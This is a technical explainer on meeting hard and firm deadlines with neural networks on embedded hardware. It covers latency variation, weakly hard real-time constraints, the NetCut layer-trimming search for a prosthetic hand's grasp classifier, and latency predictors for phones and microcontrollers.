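# Meeting hard deadlines with neural networks on embedded and robotic hardware

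## Deadlines and latency when a neural network is part of a control loop

A real-time system is a computer system that must produce correct results at the right time. Car brakes, flight computers and powered artificial hands depend on such systems. For decades, these systems ran short programs that engineers wrote by hand and could time fairly exactly. Many now also run neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples and consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Neural networks are good at things that hand-written code does badly, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, but they need far more computation and their running time varies between runs.

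Deadlines are harder to meet on embedded hardware, meaning a computer built into a larger device. It has little power and cooling, and all programs on the chip often have to share a single memory.

### The loop from sensor to actuator

A control loop repeats the same cycle of steps at a fixed rate. A sensor takes a reading, software turns the reading into an estimate of what is going on, a controller computes a command, and an actuator such as a motor or a valve carries it out. The machine moves, and the sensor takes its next reading. A neural network usually produces the estimate and sometimes also computes the command.

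A neural network's output describes the world at the time of the sensor reading, but the world keeps changing while the network runs. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres in 100 milliseconds. If a network locates a pedestrian perfectly but takes 400 milliseconds to do so, the distance it reports is more than four metres too long by the time the brakes can use it.

Sometimes the network's output is not ready when the actuator needs it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Real-Time scheduling* (Lipari and Palopoli, 2015), the control task writes its command into a buffer, and the actuator reads the buffer at a set time. If the task is late, the actuator reads the previous command again. One repeat often does no harm, but too many, either in total or in a row, can make the machine unstable.

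A constant delay is much easier to handle than a varying one, because the designer can include it in the mathematical model of the machine and compensate for it. One way to make a varying delay constant is to hold every output until a fixed time after the sensor reading, even when it is ready sooner. Every cycle then has the longest delay the designer allows, and the network must always finish by that time.

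The deadline is the latest time at which the system waiting for an output can still use it. Inference latency is the time a trained network takes to turn one input into one output. Response time is the time from a task's release, when it could first start, to the finished output. It is longer than inference latency because it includes waiting, copying and scheduling. Slack is the time left between the finished output and the deadline, and jitter is the variation in latency or response time from one cycle to the next.

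Deadlines are classified as hard, firm, or soft according to what happens when a system misses them. A hard deadline must never be missed, because a late output counts as a failure; electronically controlled brakes are the standard example. With a firm deadline, a late output is worthless and the system discards it, but occasional misses are tolerable. With a soft deadline, a late output keeps some of its value. For example, a video player that decodes a frame late shows a few blocky artifacts and keeps playing.

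### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a control loop runs at 60 Hz, so each cycle lasts 16.7 ms. Reading the camera, computing the command and sending it to the motor together take 9 ms, which leaves 7.7 ms for the network. An engineer times ten thousand runs of the network and finds a median of 6 ms. Judged by the median, the network appears to meet its deadline with 1.7 ms to spare.

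The same measurements have a p99 of 7.7 ms, meaning that 99% of measured times do not exceed 7.7 ms (the median is the p50). So about 1% of cycles are late. At 60 cycles a second, that is one every 1.7 seconds, or more than 2,000 an hour.

Suppose the engineer finds a faster network whose p99.99 is 7.7 ms. Late cycles now come about three minutes apart. To reduce them to one an hour, 7.7 ms would have to be near the p99.9995, and ten thousand runs, less than three minutes of operation, are far too few to estimate that percentile reliably. A hard deadline has to be checked against the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time the program can take on the given hardware, rather than a percentile. The longest time measured in tests may be well short of the WCET.

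The example also assumes that the other stages take exactly 9 ms in every cycle, and they seldom do.

### Why latency varies

Some of the variation in latency comes from the input. Many networks do the same arithmetic for every image, but the amount of work in the surrounding steps may depend on the image. A two-stage object detector first proposes regions that might contain something, then classifies each one, and software then turns the remaining regions into a list of objects. A busy street takes more work than an empty road because it yields more proposals. A one-stage detector evaluates a fixed set of positions, so its latency varies less.

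Models that write out their reasoning vary in latency for a different reason. They run once for every word or fragment of a word they produce, so longer answers take longer. *FactorDrive* (2026), a driving model of this kind, took 3.46 seconds on average across 400 scenes, running alone on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre processor. That is too long for any control cycle. The length of the generated text may account for part of the variation in its latency.

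The operating system adds its own variation, because a processor usually has several tasks to run and a scheduler decides which goes next. In an example from Lipari and Palopoli, three tasks need 1 unit of time in every 4, 2 in every 5 and 2 in every 6. They use 1/4 + 2/5 + 2/6 = 98% of the processor's time, and a scheduler that always runs the most urgent task first can meet every deadline. But if the 1-unit task takes 2 units for its first three runs, all three tasks miss deadlines, including the two that kept to their allotted time. Linux can give each task a fixed time budget, so that an overrun delays only the task that caused it. But on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in a network, an urgent job generally has to wait for work that has already started.

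On many embedded chips, the GPU and the ordinary processor cores share memory, so another program can also slow a network down without using the GPU. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, timed a small image classifier on a Jetson Orin, one of NVIDIA's embedded boards, while two processor cores wrote to memory as fast as they could. This raised the median time from 4.70 to 5.30 ms. The increase is only 13%, but the times vary so little that it can determine whether the network meets its deadline. With the other program running, the network would have missed a 5.0 ms deadline in every cycle, a 5.5 ms deadline in about 0.25% of cycles, and a 6.0 ms deadline in at most 0.002%.

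Latency also depends on clock frequency, which chips lower to save power when the load is light and to limit heat when they get too hot. Computation that takes 5 ms at 1,000 MHz takes about 10 ms at 500 MHz. A test on a cool board at full speed can therefore underestimate how long the computation takes after an hour in a closed case. On some boards the memory clock changes separately, which also affects latency.

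### Measurements on driving networks

*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) is the most thorough early study of these effects in driving. The researchers worked mainly on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older board of the same family, and used street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They fixed the clocks at their maximum and shut down all other user programs, which removes much of what the previous paragraphs describe, but the variation was still large. The times below run from reading the image to the finished result, and the range is the longest time minus the shortest.

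| Network | Task | Mean (ms) | Range (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | object detection, one-stage | 173 | 57 |
| SSD MobileNetv2 | object detection, one-stage | 144 | 70 |
| Faster R-CNN | object detection, two-stage | 413 | 128 |
| Mask R-CNN | object detection, two-stage | 266 | 104 |
| LaneNet | lane detection | 82 | 282 |
| PINet | lane detection | 127 | 263 |
| Deeplabv3 | labelling every pixel | 149 | 19 |

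LaneNet has the lowest mean latency of the seven networks but also the widest range, so a designer who chose by average speed would pick the least predictable one. Setting its deadline by the worst time observed, about 340 ms, would waste reserved processor time, because more than 95% of runs finish within 160 ms.

For Faster R-CNN, the correlation between post-processing time and the number of detected objects was 0.98, which fits the account of two-stage detectors above. More surprisingly, adding artificial rain to the images reduced PINet's mean time from 229 ms in dry weather to 190 ms in the heaviest rain. PINet ran faster because it proposed and found fewer lanes, so a drop in latency can mean that a network is detecting less.

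Liu and colleagues also compared Linux scheduling policies. For YOLOv3 running alone, the standard deviation was 2% of the mean under the default policy. Under the deadline-based policy, it was 13% with the deadline set at the worst observed time and 27% with the deadline set at the average time. Setting the deadline at the average time gave less steady results in all four comparisons in their table, although their text recommends it as the steadier choice.

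When two of these networks and a localisation program ran together, and their results were combined for each image, the combined results arrived 773 ms apart on average, with the longest gap exceeding ten seconds.

Those networks belong to an earlier generation, but running several at once is still a problem. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, ran three networks on an NVIDIA A10G, which is much more powerful than any embedded board. The delay from camera image to combined result ranged from 432 to 2,072 ms on one dataset and from 417 to 1,732 ms on another. Much of this delay came from queueing. The networks often processed images that were already 10 to 15 frames old, or a third to half a second at 30 frames per second.

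Liu and colleagues' remedy drops stale frames, crops images to the regions that matter, and fills in the skipped frames by extrapolating the movement of objects already found. It narrowed the ranges of measured times to 607 and 582 ms. The share of frames with a combined result rose from 8.6% to 62.5% on the first dataset, though mostly through extrapolation. The slowest network processed 322 of the 2,629 frames, up from 227. Liu and colleagues write that the design meets the hard real-time requirement of driving, but a hard deadline needs a limit that no run can exceed, and their evidence is a narrower spread of measured times.

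### Which cycles are late

A miss rate doesn't show when the misses happen. Kang also examined their timing, setting the deadline so that 0.1% of cycles, 100 out of 100,000, would miss it. If misses were independent, nearly all would be isolated. In the worst run, they fell into 26 bursts, the longest lasting 16 cycles, and the probability that a miss followed another miss was 0.74, compared with 0.001 under independence. Three repeats of that run and a run with no co-tenant also showed strong clustering. Kang could not find the cause.

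In the hypothetical 60 Hz loop with a 1% miss rate, evenly spread misses would occur 1.7 seconds apart, and each would make the machine repeat one command. If the misses came in bursts like that, 16 at a time, the bursts would be 27 seconds apart, and each would leave the machine on an old command for more than a quarter of a second.

Control engineers have a way to state which patterns they can accept. Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, observed that most systems with supposedly hard deadlines could miss some of them, provided the misses follow a known and predictable pattern. The usual form of the weakly hard condition is a pair of numbers (m, k): at least m of any k consecutive deadlines are met. In symbols, let h(i) be 1 if cycle i meets its deadline and 0 if it does not. Then for every i,

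h(i) + h(i+1) + … + h(i+k−1) ≥ m.

A hard deadline is the case m = k. In some papers, m counts the misses instead, so the same pair (m, k) can mean different things.

Take two patterns that repeat every ten cycles, with H for a deadline met and M for a miss:

- H H H H M H H H H M
- H H H H H H H H M M

Both miss 20% of deadlines and both satisfy (8, 10). Only the pattern with single misses satisfies (4, 5).

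Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a balancing robot's tilt halves in every cycle with a fresh command and grows by half in every cycle without one. Its motor cannot right it beyond 4 degrees. A push tilts it by 2 degrees just before a miss. With single misses, the tilt goes to 3 degrees, then 1.5, then 0.75. With paired misses, it goes to 3, then 4.5, and the robot falls. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) derives a stability test in which the rate of convergence is a kind of weighted average of the rates for never skipping a command and always skipping it. The two patterns score equally on that measure, even though only the paired misses make the robot fall.

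A controller's behavior also depends on when it misses deadlines. In *Beyond the Weakly Hard Model*, Pazzaglia, Pannocchi and colleagues (2018) simulated a roller that moves a sheet of paper, with two consecutive misses in every five cycles. The roller followed a different path each time they changed only where in the five cycles the misses fell. Misses have the most effect while the machine is still far from its target and little once it has settled.

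What the software does after a missed deadline also matters, and there is no settled rule for it. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Pazzaglia and colleagues got better control by letting a late computation finish than by aborting it. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, also studied a pendulum, but with a control period of 10 ms instead of 100 ms, and found that aborting kept it stable under more combinations of misses and recoveries. Across 133 models of industrial machines, they found that performance depended more on whether the actuator repeated its last command or dropped to zero after a miss than on how the late computation was handled. They also cite a survey of practitioners in which a significant share of systems had blackouts of more than ten consecutive cycles.

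### Knowing latency before deployment

There are three ways to find out in advance how long a network will take. The first is profiling, which times the network or its layers on the actual device. Profiling captures only what happened during the test. Timings also cluster within a run, so 100,000 cycles from one run carry less information than 100,000 independent ones, and Kang therefore compares whole runs. The second is to model latency with a formula or fitted function that computes it from properties of the network and the hardware. This is practical when there are thousands of candidate networks and no time to run them all, but a fitted model can't account for effects missing from its data. The third is to prove a bound on worst-case execution time (WCET), which no run can exceed, through static analysis of the program and the processor. The proof requires exact knowledge of the hardware.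 Otterness (2022), in *Developing Real-Time GPU-Sharing Platforms for Artificial-Intelligence Applications*, found the lack of this knowledge to be the main obstacle on GPUs, because their makers publish enough to write correct and fast programs but not enough to establish their timing.

Latency then has to be weighed against accuracy. The accuracy-latency frontier is the set of candidate networks for which no other candidate is both faster and more accurate. The obvious choice is the most accurate network on the frontier that meets the deadline, but this choice can depend on which latency figure is used. In the 60 Hz loop, a network with a median latency of 6.5 ms and a p99 of 7 ms is a better choice than an equally accurate one with a median of 6 ms and a p99 of 7.7 ms, although comparing medians would favor the second.

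Accuracy on the frontier is also an average over scenes. *SlackDrive* (2026) compares settings of one driving model that take 226, 84 and 54 ms, over 10,439 recorded scenes. Going from 84 ms to the full 226 ms changed the driving score by less than one point in 53% of scenes. The 226 ms setting did better in 28% and the 84 ms setting in 19%. In 21 scenes, the 226 ms setting caused a collision that the 84 ms setting avoided.

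## A prosthetic hand: choosing a network to fit a 0.9-millisecond deadline

The accuracy-latency frontier usually has gaps. When a deadline falls in a gap, the most accurate network that meets it finishes early, and the remaining time is unused. In *NetCut*, Zandigohar, Erdoğmuş and Schirner (2021) tried to use that time to improve accuracy in a robotic prosthetic hand, whose image network has a 0.9 ms deadline. They took networks that were too slow and removed layers from the end until each one just met the deadline.

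### How the hand picks a grasp

Most powered prostheses take their commands from muscles. Electrodes on the skin pick up electrical activity in the muscles that remain after an amputation (electromyography, or EMG), and software uses it to infer what the user wants. The signal isn't very dependable because electrodes shift, muscles tire, and some amputees lack the muscles that a classifier relies on.

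For this reason, the hand in *NetCut* uses a camera in its palm as well as an EMG band on the arm. A classifier processes the muscle signals, and a convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images, processes the camera's images. Each assigns a probability to each of five grasps: open palm, medium wrap, power sphere, parallel extension and palmar pinch. A fusion step combines the two sets of probabilities to choose one grasp, and motors then move the fingers into position.

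*Multimodal Fusion of EMG and Vision for Human Grasp Intent Inference* (Zandigohar, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a related system with a camera on the user's glasses. For each grasp, the system multiplies the probability from the muscle signals by the probability from the camera, then chooses the grasp with the largest product. Suppose the muscle signals give a medium wrap 50% and a palmar pinch 40%, while the camera gives them 30% and 60%. The products are 0.15 and 0.24, so the hand pinches, although the muscle signals alone would have made it wrap.

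The image network also learns from probabilities, because people pick up the same object in different ways. Zandigohar, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Creating a Deployable Grasp Type Probability Estimator for a Prosthetic Hand*, had 11 people rank the five grasps for each object. The label for a grasp is the share of people who preferred it. To score a network, they compare its probabilities u with the labels v by the angle between them:

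similarity = 1 − (2/π) · arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

"Accuracy" in *NetCut* means this similarity, not the share of correct answers. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone preferred the same grasp and the network splits its probability evenly between that grasp and another, it scores 0.5. Ignoring the image and giving all five grasps equal probability also scores about 0.5 on average over the paper's dataset, so a useful network has to score clearly higher.

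### Where the 0.9 milliseconds come from

The fingers must be in the right shape before the hand touches the object. Moving them takes up part of the time before contact, and the image network must make several predictions in the rest, because the fusion step's decision would be unreliable if it were based on one image. Zandigohar and colleagues report that, with the constraints of their system, the network must produce each prediction within 0.9 ms of receiving and preprocessing a frame. They give this as a finding from their experiments and do not break it down.

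The 0.9 ms deadline is hard to reconstruct from the published descriptions of the hand. The hand's camera delivered 30 frames a second, and the fusion step averaged its decision over two seconds, or about 60 images. To keep up with the camera, the network had to produce one answer every 33 ms, which is 37 times longer than the deadline. A network that took 5 ms would still finish well before the next image arrived, and would delay the final decision by only about 4 ms. Other tasks on the same processor may explain the tighter limit.

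The 0.9 ms is probably more a time budget that the designers allotted to the network than a point after which the grasp fails. One late prediction out of 60 would barely change a two-second average. So although *NetCut* refers to strict deadlines, this one is more like a firm deadline.

Other smart hands have far looser deadlines. Wang, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Tactile Sensors for Low Latency Embedded Smart Hands*, consider 100 ms on a microcontroller low latency. Their network identifies an object by touch, so its answer comes after contact. The whole system uses about half a watt.

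### How much delay users tolerate

Prosthesis designers have long argued about a different delay, the time the controller takes to turn a muscle signal into a command for the hand. A longer stretch of signal is easier to classify but takes longer to collect. *Deep learning–driven fine-resolution finger movement recognition from surface EMG signals* (2026) gives 150 to 250 ms as the usual recommendation for a real-time window, and *Multimodal Fusion* used 320 ms windows, starting a new one every 32 ms. Half a millisecond saved in the image network is tiny compared with windows of that length.

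Farrell, Weir and Heckathorne (2005) report in *The Effect of Controller Delay on Box and Block Test Performance* that one group wanted delays below 50 ms so that users would not notice them, another considered 300 ms acceptable, and nobody had yet objectively measured how delay affects performance.

Farrell and Weir (2007), in *The Optimal Controller Delay for Myoelectric Prostheses*, then measured it. Twenty able-bodied people wore an artificial hand and did the Box and Block Test, in which a person moves small blocks over a partition against the clock. The researchers tried seven delays from nearly zero to 300 ms, with a fast hand and a slower one. Performance fell steadily as the delay grew. Since the controller also needs time to analyse the signal, they put the best compromise at about 100 ms for fast hands and 125 ms for slower ones. (A 2014 review by Lobo-Prat, Kooren and colleagues,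 *Non-invasive control interfaces for intention detection in active movement-assistive devices*, gives their range as 100 to 175 ms, which does not match their abstract.)

A later study of actual prosthesis users complicates this. In *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021) tested twenty people with their own prosthetic hands, which had ordinary muscle control and no camera. On 14 of the hands, they measured the delay between an artificial signal at the electrode and the first finger movement. It averaged between 109 and 116 ms, except when the hand had to open from fully closed, which took 240 ms.

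When users picked up a cylinder and placed it in a tube, longer delays in the prosthetic hand went with better function where there was a clear relation, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Unwanted hand movements mattered more than delay. When users moved their arm without meaning to operate the hand, it opened or closed in 56 of 480 movements with their own socket, compared with 11 of 480 when a bandage held the electrodes firmly in place. People who had more of these unwanted movements took longer over the task and failed at it more often.

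The results of Chadwell and colleagues suggest that a longer delay may go with fewer unwanted activations. That would fit how many controllers work, since a controller that waits for several consistent readings is slower but less likely to act on a false one. The results don't show that delay helps, however. Chadwell and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, ran many correlations without correcting for their number, and recommend at least 40 participants for such a study. The delays also differed little between devices, so the results provide almost no evidence about a hand that is slower by 200 ms.

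*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (2026) measures this trade-off. Collecting more readings before acting reduced the controller's false activations but increased its delay. At the chosen setting, the median time from gesture to command was 1.95 seconds, far longer than Farrell and Weir recommend. The controller was a benchtop prototype that recognised three gestures, using signals from 13 people who had both arms.

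A user should therefore not notice a one-millisecond change in the image network's latency. If they do notice a difference between a 0.4 ms network and a 0.9 ms network, it will be because the slower one picks better grasps.

### Removing the last layers

The search for a better network began with seven networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of these, MobileNetV1 (0.5) was the best that met the deadline. The 0.5 is a width multiplier, meaning that each layer has half the usual number of channels, which makes the network faster but less accurate. The network runs in 0.36 ms with an accuracy of 0.81, leaving 0.54 ms, or 60% of the budget, unused.

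Larger networks did much better on the same task. In *Towards Creating a Deployable Grasp Type Probability Estimator*, InceptionV3 reached a similarity of 0.95, and MobileNetV2 (1.4) reached 0.93 with a fifth of InceptionV3's arithmetic. Both must be too slow for the hand, since MobileNetV1 (0.5) was the best choice available. An engineer restricted to ready-made networks therefore loses more than 0.1 in similarity and leaves part of the 0.9 milliseconds unused.

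All seven networks use transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on one task to another task. An engineer replaces the final layers, which sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, with new ones that output five grasp probabilities. The engineer first trains only the new layers on pictures of graspable objects, then trains the whole network for another 50 passes through the data at a lower learning rate.

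The early layers of an image network respond to edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any visual task. Later layers respond to increasingly specific combinations that help with the original task, such as telling apart many kinds of objects. Choosing among five grasps is much simpler, and features that distinguish one sort of bottle from another are of little use for it. So an engineer can also remove some of the late layers from the pretrained part, attach the new output layers to the last remaining layer, and retrain. Zandigohar and colleagues call the result a trimmed network.

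A network with a hundred or more layers can be cut at as many points, and each trimmed network would need retraining. Most such networks consist of repeated blocks, each a small group of layers, so the researchers compared cutting InceptionV3 one layer at a time with cutting whole blocks. Removing a whole block instead of keeping some of its layers often lowered accuracy by less than 0.03 or not at all. They therefore cut only between blocks, which left 148 trimmed networks from the seven originals, and trained all 148 to measure the effect of removing blocks.

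Latency fell almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 lost little accuracy even after more than 100 layers were removed, while the MobileNets lost a lot after the smallest cut. MobileNetV2 lost more accuracy than ResNet-50, although the two have nearly the same number of layers. The MobileNets were designed to be efficient, so they may have less spare capacity.

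### The search, step by step

Training the 148 networks took 183 hours on an NVIDIA Tesla K20m, more than a week for one deadline on one device. NetCut, the search method that gives the paper its name, avoids most of this by estimating latency before training. It assumes that, among the trimmed versions of one original, the most accurate one that meets the deadline is usually the one that comes closest to it, because it keeps the most layers. For each original network, the procedure is:

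1. Start with the measured latency of the whole network. If it meets the deadline, keep the network as it is.
2. Otherwise remove the last block and estimate the latency of what is left.
3. If the estimate is still above the deadline, remove one more block and estimate again. Repeat until the estimate is below the deadline.
4. Retrain that one version and measure its accuracy.

Once every original has produced one candidate, the search returns the most accurate one. Seven originals yield seven candidates, about 5% of the 148. The researchers trained nine in the experiment, presumably because their two latency estimators chose different cutting points for some originals. Training took 6.7 hours, about 1/27 of the time for the full search.

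The assumption behind the search looks reasonable for ResNet and the MobileNets. It matters much less for InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, whose accuracy hardly changes over a long range of cuts. An engineer who wanted some slack before the deadline could cut deeper into those two and lose little accuracy.

### Two ways to estimate latency

The first estimator uses profiling. The engineer runs each original network on the device once and records the time of every layer. Adding up the times of the remaining layers would be the obvious way to estimate a trimmed network, but the sum of all layer times always came out slightly above the measured time of the whole network, probably because the timing itself adds a little to each layer. The estimator therefore uses the layer times only as proportions:

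estimated latency = latency of the whole network × (1 − time of removed layers / time of all layers)

Suppose a network runs in 1.2 ms, but its layer times add up to 1.3 ms. Removing layers that account for 0.39 ms cuts the sum of the layer times by 0.39/1.3 = 30%, so the estimated run time is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 ms, which should meet the 0.9 ms deadline. Subtracting 0.39 ms directly from 1.2 ms would give 0.81 ms, which is too optimistic if part of the 0.39 ms is timer overhead.

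The formula spreads that overhead in proportion to each layer's time. If every layer instead carries the same overhead, short layers look slower than they are. Suppose the invented network has 50 layers, so the extra 0.1 ms is 0.002 ms per layer, and the cut removes 30 of them. Those 30 layers really take 0.39 − 0.06 = 0.33 ms, so the trimmed network takes 0.87 ms. That is 0.03 ms longer than the formula's estimate, which halves the estimated margin before the deadline from 0.06 ms to 0.03 ms.

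The other estimator is an analytical latency model for cases where layer timings are hard to get, an approach that other researchers have taken much further for phones. Its inputs are the latency of the original network and, for the trimmed one, the total number of floating-point operations, parameters and layers, and the filter sizes. A support vector regression turns these inputs into a latency. In general form, it computes

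latency(x) = b + Σ wⱼ · exp(−γ ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

where x holds the inputs for the new network, each xⱼ holds those of a network with a known latency, and training sets the weights wⱼ and the constant b. Known networks that resemble the new one count heavily in the sum, and dissimilar ones count for almost nothing. This lets the prediction follow curves that a straight line would miss. It also means that for a network unlike any in the training data, the sum shrinks to nothing and the model returns little more than b.

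| Estimator | Average relative error | Average error (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling ratio | 3.5% | 0.024 |
| Support vector regression | 4.28% | 0.029 |
| Linear regression | 23.81% | 0.092 |

The researchers tuned the support vector regression on a fifth of their data and tested it on the rest, so it predicts well from few examples, at least for networks related to those it has seen. It was the more accurate estimator for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Linear regression is unusable here because its average error is a tenth of the deadline.

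### What the hand gained

Both estimators led to a trimmed ResNet-50. One version, ResNet/94, improved accuracy by 5.7%, and the other, ResNet/114, by 2.2%. If these are relative gains over MobileNetV1 (0.5), like the other gains in the paper, accuracy rises from 0.81 to about 0.86 with ResNet/94 and about 0.83 with ResNet/114.

The abstract of *NetCut* reports a gain of up to 10.43%, which comes from a different network, MobileNetV1 (0.5) with one block removed. This cannot be the gain at 0.9 ms, because the untrimmed MobileNetV1 (0.5) already meets that deadline. The trimmed version runs in less than 0.36 ms but should be less accurate, since MobileNets lose accuracy with every cut. The 10.43% is most likely a comparison with MobileNetV1 (0.25), the ready-made choice for a deadline a little under 0.36 ms. *NetCut* reports an average improvement of 5.0% across all the trimmed networks.

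The difference between 5.7% and 2.2% shows how much the result depends on the latency estimate. If the number in the name counts removed layers, as the accuracies suggest, one estimator led the search to remove 20 more layers than the other. The search removes too many layers and loses accuracy when the estimate is too high, and it produces a network that misses the deadline when the estimate is too low.

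The winner, a trimmed ResNet-50, was not on the earlier paper's shortlist. That paper had compared 23 ready-made networks and kept only those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and amount of arithmetic. *NetCut* added ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to the candidates. Filtering networks by their untrimmed performance can therefore discard the one that would be best after trimming.

It is less clear how much a user would gain from 0.05 more similarity. Suppose everyone prefers the same grasp for an object, and the network divides its probability between that grasp and one other. A score of 0.81 then means the network gives the right grasp a probability of about 76%, and a score of 0.86 means about 81%. The network ranks the right grasp first in both cases, so the extra five percentage points would change what the hand does only when the muscle signals point fairly strongly to another grasp,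 or for objects on which the network is much worse than its average.

### How much margin the deadline needs

Each latency in *NetCut* is an average of 800 runs on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, taken after 200 runs to warm up the GPU. The researchers timed only the computation on the GPU, excluding the transfer of input and output. Like the median in the 60 Hz example, an average hides late runs. If 792 runs took 0.87 ms and eight took 1.87 ms, the average would still be only 0.88 ms.

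Even a list of all 800 times would only loosely limit our estimate of how often the network misses its deadline. If none of 800 independent runs is late, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/800, or 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence. At 30 frames a second, that is one late answer about every nine seconds. Runs in one session are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The warm-up matters especially for a hand because people use their hands in short episodes with pauses between them. The first runs after a pause determine how the hand grasps a cup, and the test leaves those runs out. With a 30 Hz camera, a 0.9 ms network would also keep the GPU busy less than 3% of the time, and some chips lower their clock speed when they are so lightly loaded.

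NetCut's selection rule adds to the problem because it accepts the first version whose estimated latency is below the deadline. A version whose actual latency is just above the deadline can pass if the estimator underestimates it, so the chosen networks are more likely than others to be slower than predicted. The published algorithm does not time the chosen network before returning it. An engineer should do so, since timing takes seconds and training takes most of an hour.

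MobileNetV1 (0.5) averages 0.36 ms, so a run could take two and a half times that long and still meet the 0.9 ms deadline. A trimmed network that averages 0.88 ms can overrun by only 2%. Some of the 0.54 ms that MobileNetV1 (0.5) leaves unused, which *NetCut* counts as lost accuracy, therefore helps prevent missed deadlines when a run is slower than average.

The paper has no measurements of the Xavier's worst times with these networks, but Kang's test on a Jetson Orin gives a rough idea of the margin needed. With another program loading the memory, all but 0.002% of cycles in that test stayed under 6.0 ms, which is 28% above the median without that load. If the hand's network slowed by the same proportion, its typical latency would have to be at most 0.70 ms, or 0.68 ms if the engineer relied on the profiling ratio and allowed for its average error. That would leave about 0.3 ms for data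 transfer and for using a slower, more accurate network.

However, the slowdown may not be proportional to the network's running time. In Kang's test it was 1.3 ms, and if a disturbance on the hand's computer added a fixed delay of that size, no network would meet a 0.9 ms deadline every time. The only way to find out is to time the trimmed network, including cold starts, on the actual board while the EMG classifier, camera driver and motor control are all running.

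That would support a statement about miss rates. Guaranteeing a hard deadline would require a bound on worst-case execution time, and GPU makers don't publish enough information to derive one. For this hand, it may be easier to plan for misses. When the network is late, the fusion step can skip that frame and use earlier ones, and the engineer can check how many consecutive frames the fusion step can skip before the choice of grasp changes.

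### Testing the grasp itself

None of the group's later papers on choosing grasps reports a prosthetic hand picking things up. For *Multimodal Fusion*, five people without amputations moved everyday objects around a table with their own hands while wearing electrodes and an eye tracker. The researchers then ran their classifiers on the recordings. During the reach, muscle signals alone identified the grasp in 81.6% of cases, the camera alone in 80.5%, and the two together in 95.3%. The muscle classifier recognised that a grasp was coming more than 700 ms before it began, which the researchers consider enough time to shape a robotic hand, though they did not test this with one.

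Zandigohar, Dasari and Schirner (2025), in *Grasp-HGN*, trained networks on some types of object and tested them on others. A YOLO object detector chose the right grasp for 80.3% of familiar types and 15.3% of unfamiliar ones. Guessing among the dataset's 13 grasps would score 7.7%. The drop on unfamiliar types is much larger than the gain from trimming. They say earlier work on visual grasp selection, including their own, had never tested unfamiliar objects.

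Their remedy combines a small network on the hand's computer with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model in a data centre. The small network chooses a grasp first, and if its confidence is low, the large model can override that choice. On a mixture of images in which they assumed 80% of objects were of familiar types, the combination chose the right grasp in 86% of cases, compared with 71.3% for the small network alone.

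Zandigohar and colleagues introduce their 150 ms deadline as the time the motors need before contact, but then use it as a limit on average latency. The combined system averages 117.8 ms, which they call 2.2 times faster than the large model alone, so the large model must take about 260 ms. The small network is almost a hundred times faster, so to reach that average, more than 40% of the images must go to the data centre, and their answers arrive well after 150 ms. They suggest ignoring answers that come too late, but a 150 ms cutoff would discard most of the corrections that raise the system's accuracy.

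Whether that would be a mistake depends on how bad a late grasp is. *Grasp-HGN* weighs lateness against error with a proposed "User Upsetness Index", which adds 1 point for a correct but late grasp and 5 for a wrong one, on the grounds that a slow hand is still usable but a wrong grasp fails. This scoring makes the deadline soft. The researchers chose the penalties themselves, and they write that setting them properly will take experiments with human subjects.

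## Phones and edge boards: predicting latency before a model is deployed

NetCut estimated the latency of 148 trimmed networks on one board. Neural architecture search, in which software designs the networks, produces far more candidates. *nn-Meter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such method, ProxylessNAS, considers about 300,000 networks in a single round. Timing them all on a phone at one minute each would take about seven months, and the developer would have to repeat the measurements for the next phone.

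Latency predictors replace most of this work with arithmetic. The main kinds are operation counts, tables of layer times, regressions on measured kernels, and graph neural networks. The predictor in *Partition-Aware Scheduling for Mobile Heterogeneous Inference Co-Execution* (2026) takes about 18 microseconds to estimate the latency of one layer.

### Counting operations

The simplest predictor has one input, the number of multiply-accumulates (MACs) in the network. A MAC is one multiplication followed by one addition. A convolution, the most common layer in image networks, slides small filters over its input. Its count is

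MACs = C_in × C_out × K² × H × W

for K × K filters, C_in input channels, C_out output channels and an output of H × W points. The engineer times a few networks, fits a straight line through latency against MACs, and reads the other latencies off the line. Many papers count floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead, which amounts to nearly the same thing.

This can work well on very simple chips. Jain, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Benchmarking of AI Models on ARM Cortex Processors*, ran slimmed-down versions of four small networks on three microcontrollers without an operating system. A straight line fitted the times with an R² of at least 0.93, where

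R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

R² is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always gives the mean of the measured times. At an R² of 0.93, the typical error is still about a quarter of the spread in latencies (√0.07 ≈ 0.26). A predictor this accurate can tell a 20 ms network from a 200 ms one, but perhaps not a 9 ms network from an 11 ms one.

A neural network layer with fewer multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) can take longer to run than one with more. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022) measured 66 ms for a layer with 295,000 MACs and 40 ms for one with 590,000, both on an Arduino Nano. The software library has a fast routine that handles several numbers per instruction, but the smaller layer had too few input channels to use it for most of its work.

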